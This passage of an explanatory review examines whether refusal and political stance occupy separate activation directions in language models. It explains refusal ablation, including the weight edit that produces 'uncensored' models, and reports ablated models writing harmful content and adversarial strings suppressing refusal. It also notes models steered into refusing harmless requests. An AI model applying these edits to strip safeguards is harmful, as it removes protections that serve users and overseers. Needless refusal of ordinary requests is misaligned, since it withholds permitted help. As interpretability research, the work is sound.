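# Are political stance and refusal separate directions inside language models?

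## What does it mean for two behaviours to be separate directions?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Several developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can alter them. One popular alteration removes refusal, producing a refusal-ablated model, which users call "abliterated" or "uncensored".

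Some people choose an uncensored model for political reasons. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) describes the appeal for users in Taiwan. Several of the strongest open-weight model families come from developers in China, where regulations require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values". A user may expect an uncensored version to discuss Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown without Beijing's framing. But the people who make these versions derive their edits from harmful and harmless requests and test them on the same kind of request, without considering political opinion. How a model stores the two behaviours determines whether removing refusal also changes its politics, and whether adjusting its politics changes what it refuses. Researchers usually describe that storage in terms of geometry.

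### Activations, directions and edits

While a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called the residual stream. Each of the model's 32 layers computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

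A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, refusal and liberal or conservative perspective among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions. It also lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. Evidence that one model represents one concept as a direction does not establish the same for another concept or another model.

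The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

r = (average h on harmful prompts) − (average h on harmless prompts)

Here h stands for an activation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 prompts on each side of the subtraction and repeated it at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. From these candidates they kept the vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which is the refusal direction.

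A linear probe learns a direction, w, from labelled examples. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight and adds up the results, w·h, and training adjusts the weights until the sum is high for one class of prompts and low for the other. High accuracy can mean very little. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to tell 24 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government from 24 matched controls. Accuracy was 100% in all nine models, at every layer tested. In Qwen3-8B, one of those models, the same kind of probe also scored 100% on food against technology and, from the third layer onward, on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any grouping. A better test is to train the probe on all the topics but one, such as Tibet, and then try it on that one. At the best layer of each model,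 accuracy on held-back topics ran from 94 to 100%, so these models do seem to carry a general signal for political sensitivity.

Once a researcher has a direction, there are two standard ways to intervene on it. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and the sign. Directional ablation removes a component instead:

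h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

The dot product h·r̂ measures how far h extends along r̂. The formula subtracts that much, leaving h′ with no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues ablated r̂ at every layer and token, and showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. After these edits, no layer can write along r̂. Refusal-ablated models are made with this method or a variant of it.

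Ablation sets a component to zero, a value it may never take in normal use. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that there is no guarantee the edited activation will be meaningful, and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. This matters for any study of side effects because a damaged model may also give odd political answers.

The best direction for reading a concept from a model's activations may not suit changing that concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats a steering vector and a probe as different kinds of mathematical object, although both are stored as lists of numbers. A steering vector v is a displacement added to an activation, while a probe w is a function that turns an activation into a single number. Under a change of coordinates h → Ah, the steering vector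 becomes Av and the probe becomes A⁻ᵀw, so two vectors that were identical can then point in different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless the lengths of the vectors are strictly limited. A probe that predicts a model's political leaning therefore gives only a candidate direction for changing it, which still has to be tested.

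A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds many directions at once. It approximates an activation as h ≈ b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where b is a constant, each W is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and nearly all the coefficients x are zero for any given activation. Researchers call these directions features. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its coefficient made the model write about the bridge.

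### Recognising a topic, declining to answer, taking a side

Suppose someone asks a model what happened in Beijing in June 1989. The model's activations may encode that the topic is politically sensitive, and the model may decline to answer or give one side's account. People call all three "censorship", but each is measured differently and may have its own direction.

A model can recognise a sensitive topic without changing how it responds. Probes could read political sensitivity from Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, yet Frank found that it refused none of the political prompts in English and 6.2% of them in Chinese. Frank argues that models detect topics easily, but that a separate learned step, which Frank calls routing, links the detected topic to a refusal, a slanted answer or a plain one.

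Research on harmful requests provides more direct evidence of such a gap. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. They then gave models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible replies. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction could make the models refuse harmless instructions. The experiment did not involve politics, but it gives a reason to expect that noticing a sensitive topic and declining to discuss it could also be separate.

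Refusal and political stance, the side a model takes on a contested statement, can also vary separately. Frank had an automated judge rate answers to Chinese-language political prompts from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Communist Party talking points). Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 prompts and averaged 4.83 on the rest. The later Qwen3.5-9B refused none and averaged 5.00. The judge's scores are rough and useful for little beyond ranking models, but an audit that only counted refusals would have rated the later model as freer.

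Which of these things a direction tracks depends on the prompts used to find it. Subtracting ordinary prompts from politically sensitive ones gives a political-sensitivity direction, which tracks the topic rather than a side. To get a partisan direction, researchers have to contrast text from opposing political sides, and even then the result may be incomplete. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), a model with a partisan direction removed wrote a neutral biography of Bernie Sanders, but it still continued the prompt "Medicare for All would" in a recognisably conservative way.

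Stance is also awkward to measure, because models differ in how readily they say yes to anything. Ko handles this by pairing opposed statements, one consistent with the position of Taiwan's government and one with Beijing's, and subtracting:

d = P(yes to the Taiwanese statement) − P(yes to the Beijing statement)

If a model becomes more likely to answer yes in general (acquiescence), both terms rise and the effect largely cancels out. This mattered in one of the two model pairs that Ko compared, where the refusal-ablated version answered yes more often to statements from both sides. On a questionnaire with statements from only one side, that would have looked like a change of opinion.

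### Two senses of "separate"

Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For unit vectors, it equals the dot product. Two directions are geometrically separable when their cosine similarity is close to zero.

Being nearly perpendicular is weak evidence that two directions are separate, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that for random pairs of vectors in about 8,000 dimensions, the 99.9% interval for the cosine was ±0.036. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened an earlier argument that treated near-perpendicular concept vectors as a sign of independence, because random concepts are also nearly perpendicular.

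The cosine expected by chance is far higher at some token positions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations at the token just before a model's reply, where it commits to answering or refusing, vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, depending on the model. The chance cosine for two unrelated directions in the full space of OLMo-3-7B is 0.012, but at that token the 95th percentile of the chance distribution was 0.41, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.51. A cosine of 0.3 at that token would therefore be within the range expected by chance, even though it would be far above chance in the full space.

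Causal separability concerns what happens when someone makes an edit. Two behaviours are causally separable if changing one through its direction leaves the other unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a formal version of the condition, under the name causal selectivity. In slightly simplified notation:

P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h)

For two behaviours to be separate directions, moving the activation along the direction v for one behaviour must not change the probability of the other, z. If that probability changes, the behaviours are entangled.

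### A worked example

Let ŝ be a unit vector for political stance, and let c = ŝ·r̂ be its cosine with the refusal direction r̂. Ablating r̂ turns ŝ into ŝ − c r̂, whose component along the original stance direction is 1 − c².

Frank measured cosines near 0.06 and near 0.93 between political-sensitivity and safety directions in different models, so those values are realistic extremes. At c = 0.06, the two directions are about 87 degrees apart, and ablating refusal leaves 1 − 0.0036, or 99.6%, of the stance vector's reading. At c = 0.93, they are about 22 degrees apart, and ablating refusal leaves only 13.5%.

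The figure of 99.6% makes the edit sound harmless, but it describes the stance vector alone. A real activation contains other things, and on a prompt that the model is about to refuse it may contain a large refusal component. The stance reading of an activation h changes under ablation as follows:

ŝ·h′ = ŝ·h − (h·r̂)c

Suppose h has a component of 10 along r̂ and a component of 1 at right angles to r̂, in the plane that r̂ and ŝ share. Removing the component along r̂ lowers the stance reading by 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, from about 1.6 to 1.0. The reading falls by more than a third, even though almost any researcher would describe the two directions as perpendicular. With c = 0.93, it would fall from about 9.7 to 0.4.

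A shift of 0.6 is negligible if the stance readings of left-leaning and right-leaning texts typically differ by 20, but it covers more than half the gap if they differ by 1. The shift grows with the refusal component, so it is largest for prompts the model is closest to refusing, which may well include provocative political questions.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If c is exactly zero, the formula gives no shift. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) set out this identity and explain that it proves little because it holds only at the layer where the edit takes place. Later layers are nonlinear and can combine the two directions.

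Even if the stance and refusal directions are exactly perpendicular, a later layer can combine their readings. Suppose a neuron there computes max(0, s − r), where s is the stance reading and r the refusal reading. With s = 2 and r = 5, the neuron outputs 0, and the leaning has no effect on the text. Ablating the refusal direction sets r to 0. The stance reading is still 2, but the neuron now outputs 2, and a reader who used to get a refusal gets a slanted answer. Studies that measure only activations and studies that measure only answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model's politics changed, and both would be reporting correctly.

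Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar interaction in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They trained a second refusal direction to be perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means one, then ablated each in turn and tracked the other across all layers on 128 harmful instructions. In the later layers, removing either direction weakened the other, so they proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. It requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. This standard catches nonlinear effects that a single cosine between the two directions misses, but it describes activations, not the model's output.

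The angle between two directions predicted side effects poorly in the two studies that checked it on a large scale. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models along one of seven behaviours at a time, including refusal and sycophancy, at a fixed relative strength and measured the effect on the others. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed side effect and 0.04 with its size, ignoring sign. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, covered 67 behaviours in three models and found that the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine with the refusal direction, a check that safety researchers commonly use, showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Neither study included partisan stance, so the figures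 for politics could differ, but a low cosine between refusal and stance is still weak evidence that an edit is safe.

### Testing both edits

The alternative is to edit the model and measure what changes. A full test requires removing refusal and measuring stance, then changing stance and measuring refusal. It also needs controls, such as steering along random directions. When Ong and colleagues did this, scores on a four-point scale moved by only about 0.007, so the much larger effects they saw were not just a result of disturbing the model. A finding of "no effect" can only rule out effects large enough to detect, and the smallest they could detect was 0.10 to 0.12.

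A two-way test has four possible outcomes.

If neither edit affects the other behaviour, refusal and stance are causally separable. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) comes close to this result for a different pair, the risks a model takes and the risks it reports taking. With the self-report directions removed, steering kept 92 to 97% of its effect on behaviour. With the behaviour directions removed, it kept 102% of its effect on self-report in the only condition reported.

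Removing refusal may shift a model's political stance even if changing its stance doesn't affect refusal. In that case, a user who uncensors a model would also change its politics, but a developer could correct a political lean without rechecking every safety behaviour. Removing refusal can affect tasks that have little to do with refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their refusal-ablated versions predict whether Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, a task the original models never refused. The ablated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. Fafuła did not test whether making a model more optimistic changes how often it refuses, so the result is equally consistent with a one-way effect and a mutual one. Reblitz-Richardson ablated refusal in OLMo-3 and found moral judgment almost unchanged,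 at 0.73 against 0.75, but that result also doesn't show how editing moral judgment would affect refusal.

The one-way effect may also run in the other direction, so that changing a model's political stance alters what it refuses, but removing refusal doesn't change its stance. This is the awkward case for developers, because trying to balance a model's politics might also weaken its safeguards or make it decline ordinary questions.

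Editing either behaviour may also change the other, and the two effects can differ in size or even in sign. Among the pairs of behaviours that affected each other in the experiments by Ong and colleagues, between 18 and 26% had effects with opposite signs, depending on the model. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both effects.

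## Is refusal one direction or several?

Researchers who remove refusal from a model before measuring its politics usually remove a direction derived from harmful requests. If models refuse political questions through a different mechanism, this edit may leave those refusals in place. The evidence for a single mechanism starts with Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction in each of the 13 chat models they examined. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

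### The original result

The researchers estimated each direction by difference in means, then tested the effects of removing it and adding it. They first ablated the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unedited models refused nearly all of these, and the edited ones refused far fewer. Llama 3 8B, for example, normally declined to write an article falsely claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but it wrote the article once the direction was removed. The researchers then added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results indicate that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal.

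Removing the direction raised Qwen 7B's compliance with a separate set of 159 harmful requests from 7% to 79%. Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from zero to 23% when the model had Meta's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), and reached 80% without it. The edit was the same with and without the prompt, so how much refusal depends on this direction varies with the context.

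The direction also matters in models that nobody has edited. Some strings of apparently meaningless text make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and Arditi and colleagues found that one such string strongly suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. However, they called their result an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, removing it might do little to change how a model handles political questions, since few of them are harmful.

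### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons, not only harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts these reasons into 11 categories and estimates a direction for each in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human, and two cover questions too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

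None of the 11 categories covers political or opinion questions. Every category includes prompts about politics and law, but they are included because the request is harmful, impossible or unclear, not because the topic is politically sensitive. The study can therefore show how similar these kinds of refusal are to each other, but not how similar political refusal is to any of them.

In Gemma, the refusal directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction for general safety refusals had a similarity of only 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. The median across all 55 pairs was about 0.57, and most of the pairs above 0.6 were between two safety-related categories. Directions re-estimated from fresh prompts in the same category had a similarity of about 0.97 or higher with the originals, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences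 between categories.

The method could produce a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions even if they had no overlap, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose that the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions are then the sides that meet at the harmless corner, and the 60-degree angle between them has a cosine of 0.5. The median pair in this study is only slightly closer than that, so the argument for a shared core has to depend on the results of interventions.

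Steering gives the strongest support. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. When they steered Gemma hard along any of the 11 directions, it refused at least 92% of both kinds. They describe the directions as a single control knob for refusal. The effects were less alike at less than a third of the full strength, where the share of harmless prompts Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%, where they had started.

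The choice of direction also changed the wording of refusals. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human made every refusal cite the model's limits as an AI, even on prompts it normally refused as harmful. The direction for hate speech mostly produced refusals on safety or ethical grounds.

### How far one edit reaches

The directions behaved less alike under ablation, which is closer to what the makers of refusal-ablated models do. In Gemma, no single-category direction removed more than 14% of refusals across all the categories. In the main results, a direction from mixed categories removed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a shared core. Those figures match the best result in their appendix from several ways of choosing prompts, and in Qwen's case the prompts came from one safety dataset, not a mixture.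 Directions from plain mixtures of all 11 categories removed an average of 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen over five random draws.

The outcome also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Two directions for Gemma were each estimated from 32 harmful prompts in the same safety dataset, but ablating one removed 1.8% of the model's refusals and ablating the other removed 75.8%. Two people could therefore both report ablating "the refusal direction" and have very different models.

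Results for the more effective of those two directions are the best available evidence of how far an edit aimed at harmful requests affects other refusals. Joad and colleagues estimated this direction the same way in each model and reported its effect separately for the seven safety-related categories (which include harmless requests that sound dangerous) and the other four.

| Model | Safety-related refusals removed | Other refusals removed |
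|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |

The edit reduced other kinds of refusal in all three models, but three-quarters of them remained in Gemma. These shares also depend on the test prompts. In another test of a safety-derived direction, only 34 to 45% of Gemma's refusals in the same four categories remained.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for what the categories have in common. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each one was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Steering with just ten top-ranked features reproduced the general rise in refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect. Some overlap would have occurred anyway, because most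 of the lists use the same harmless prompts for comparison. The features are also hard to name. Automated labelling described one as a feature for harmful public communications when it used prompts from all the datasets, but for unsupported media formats when it used only requests beyond the model's abilities.

Other researchers have also found that safety refusals have a simpler structure than other refusals. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) could control safety refusals with one direction, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for wrongly refused harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those for refused harmful ones, so an edit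 along a few directions might miss part of the behaviour. Political refusals could resemble either group, and they would be easier to edit if they resembled safety refusals.

### Several directions for the same refusals

Even for harmful requests alone, directions other than the usual one also work. Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until it behaved like a refusal direction. Adding more of it had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

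They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. With two such vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter should control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The result has limits, because as they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cones worked poorly, especially in smaller models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used another method and also found refusal spread over several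 dimensions, in both reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen models.

Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms, because later layers can link them, as they did for the perpendicular pair in Gemma 2 2B. To find directions that aren't linked this way, Wollschläger and colleagues penalised the search whenever ablating one direction changed how strongly the activations expressed the other at any layer. The search found two directions that barely affected each other, which is close to representational independence.

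The researchers repeated the search and found several directions that each controlled refusal and were independent of the earlier ones, although later directions tended to be weaker. Ablating several together suppressed more refusal than ablating one. Combining ordinary difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the refusal mechanism. The researchers trained all the independent directions towards the same target answers, so the search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal. They did not look for a mechanism specific to political refusals.

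Removing any one of several directions can suppress refusal, but the side effects differ, which complicates any study of them. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation left most benchmark scores nearly unchanged but consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the usual direction with ones they found by search. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8 on TruthfulQA before any edit, 63.3 without the usual direction and 67.9 without theirs. Across seven models, their directions reduced the loss by 40% on average. If a model's politics shift after one of these edits, another way of removing refusal might not cause the same shift.

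### Harm without refusal, and refusal without harm

The standard method compares harmful prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. Because harm and refusal vary together in these prompts, the method can't distinguish a direction for harm from a direction for refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two directions by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

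At the last token of the instruction, the activations clustered by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful instructions than to harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, the activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or comply, so the accepted harmful instructions lay closer to the harmless ones. Steering along the harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless requests. This fits a two-step process in which the model first represents the instruction as harmful and then, partly as a result, refuses. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal was largely intact in models that had been further trained to accept harmful instructions.

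Later work supports the distinction between harm and refusal. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers, and that the same structure appears in five model families.

Refusals of harmless questions are the more relevant exception for politics. Joad and colleagues subtracted answered harmless prompts from refused harmless prompts in Gemma, so harmfulness was not part of the comparison. The resulting direction had an average cosine of only 0.10 with the standard refusal direction. They concluded that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than to refusal in general. The new direction was less stable, and its cosine with a standard direction from another dataset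 was 0.39, so the exact figure of 0.10 means little. Still, a model that declines to answer a harmless question about Taiwan's status may be relying on something that the standard direction mostly misses.

### Refusal in other languages

Refusal could also rely on separate mechanisms in different languages, which matters for political topics because some models refuse them more often in one language than in another. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages and tested whether a direction from one language works in the rest. Ablating the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to near or above 90% in the languages where the models had previously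 refused reliably.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English, so there was little refusal to remove. Refusal was also hard to add. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, though deriving them from translations of the same prompts may have made them look more alike. The languages differed more in how clearly the models separated harmful from harmless requests. On a standard measure of how distinct two clusters are, where 1 is the maximum, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.23 in Chinese. Languages could therefore share a refusal direction and still have very different rates of refusal. If a model answers a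 political question in English and declines it in Chinese, the Chinese version may activate the same refusal direction more strongly.

### Refusal in reasoning models

Most of these studies used models that begin their reply immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and any part of that chain can lead to a refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and then five answers from each chain. Across four open-weight models, answers varied much less within a chain than between chains, so the reasoning at least partly determines whether the model refuses. In GPT-OSS-20B, it did so almost completely.

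For some prompts, different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes. With these prompts, the first sentence often determined whether a version of Llama 8B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs would comply. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision emerged more gradually.

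Directional ablation increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models that don't reason before answering. It also did more damage, with scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically falling by 5 to 30% of their original value. Damage on that scale could itself change political answers, so researchers who find a political shift after ablating refusal in a reasoning model need to check whether the model has become worse at reasoning.

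### A prediction for political refusals

If different kinds of refusal share a core, an edit aimed at harmful requests should also make a model decline fewer political questions, even if the edit was made without political prompts. This is a prediction, since none of these studies measured political refusals separately. Results from Joad and colleagues suggest that the effect would be partial. Their safety-derived direction removed 25 to 76% of refusals unrelated to safety, depending on the model.

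Where political refusals fall in that range may depend on the reason given for refusing. Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts so that each kept its subject but asked for something beyond the model's abilities, then estimated a new direction from the rewritten prompts. When they steered Gemma along it, 26 of 50 responses cited the model's limits as an AI, up from 6. Two other rewrites of the safety prompts had no measurable effect, so the evidence is mixed, but the researchers concluded that their directions mainly reflect the reason for a refusal, not its topic. On that view, refusing because a subject is too sensitive is a policy refusal, much like refusing a harmful request, and the edit should remove most such refusals. Refusing because an AI has no opinions is closer to the categories where more refusals remained after the edit.

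The test is to ablate a direction estimated only from harmful and harmless requests, then count refusals on harmful prompts and on political ones. The prediction fails if the model starts answering the harmful prompts but still declines the political ones about as often as before. The model must initially refuse enough political questions for a drop to be visible. This rules out models like Qwen3.5-9B, which declined none in Frank's test. Even a large drop would not show that the model's stance had changed, because there are no earlier answers to compare for the questions it used to refuse.

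## How do models represent sentiment and political perspective?

To test whether refusal and political stance are separate directions, researchers need to find both. Stance is harder to isolate because left-wing and right-wing texts differ in topic and tone as well as opinion. Sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) is a simpler starting point. Nearly everyone agrees that "terrible" is negative, so researchers can check a model's answers against known labels.

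### Sentiment as the simpler case

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small base models. They generated one-line film reviews from a template, filling the gaps with positive words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or negative ones such as "horrible" and "hated". They then estimated a direction from the activations at the adjectives, using five methods that included difference in means, a linear probe and a search for the direction that most changes the model's output when the value along it is swapped between reviews.

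The methods found largely similar sentiment directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with each of them. A word's sentiment along the direction also depends on context. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" is negative in the early layers and positive several layers later, once the model has processed the negation.

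Similar directions can still differ in how well they change behaviour. In Pythia 1.4B, the researchers took pairs of positive and negative phrases from film reviews and swapped only the sentiment component of their activations, at a single layer. The swap reversed the model's classification 53.5% of the time with the direction found by search, compared with 17.4% for difference in means and 0.6% for a random direction. The comparison favours the search because it optimises for this kind of swap. The gap also means that editing along a difference-in-means direction can understate how much a behaviour depends on a concept.

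For the ablation test, Pythia 2.8B labelled real film reviews as positive or negative. The test included only reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly before ablation, so its accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Ablating random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

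Ablating the direction only at the commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the full effect. The model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase at the comma, which has no sentiment of its own, and use it later. An edit at a single token may therefore leave copies of a concept elsewhere in the text.

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction might be the main component of several narrower ones, and two later papers are consistent with this. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a shared sentiment direction from additional structure that varies with usage. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports that a small set of emotion vectors captures 63 to 67% of the sentiment direction. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a probe restricted to those vectors classified 82% of film reviews correctly,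 compared with 63% for random directions and 89% for the full activation. Sentiment appears to have one dominant direction and some structure outside it. Sentiment is understood well enough to serve as a control in experiments on political censorship.

### Reading lawmakers' ideology

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar direction for politics. They used DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of the US Congress on their votes, from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. Members who vote alike get similar scores.

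The researchers asked three chat models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, naming the politician but not the party. Just before each statement began, they recorded activations from the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, rather than from the residual stream. They trained a separate linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads in each model to predict the politician's score.

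Every probe was tested on politicians it had not seen. The best head in each model reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 between predicted and actual scores, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better, which supports the idea that the information is linear. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

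The models could have memorised facts about individual politicians, so the researchers tested the same probes, without retraining, on 400 news outlets. The models wrote statements in the name of each outlet, and the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes transferred less well to 411 political parties around the world. In Llama 2, the correlation was 0.92 for New Zealand and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but only 0.53 overall and negative in some countries.

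To steer the models, Kim and colleagues changed the activation x of each selected head as follows:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's probe, σ is the standard deviation of its activations, and α sets the strength and political side of the steering. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated their slant. The correlation between α and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. When α was above 30 or below −30, most of the text was incoherent.

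Steering sometimes changed the model's argument but not its conclusion. When the researchers gave Llama 2 a factual summary of a US nuclear energy law passed after its training data ended, it supported the law whichever way they steered it. It praised the benefits for the climate and marginalised communities when steered left, and energy security and lower dependence on Russia and China when steered right.

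### Steering in other languages

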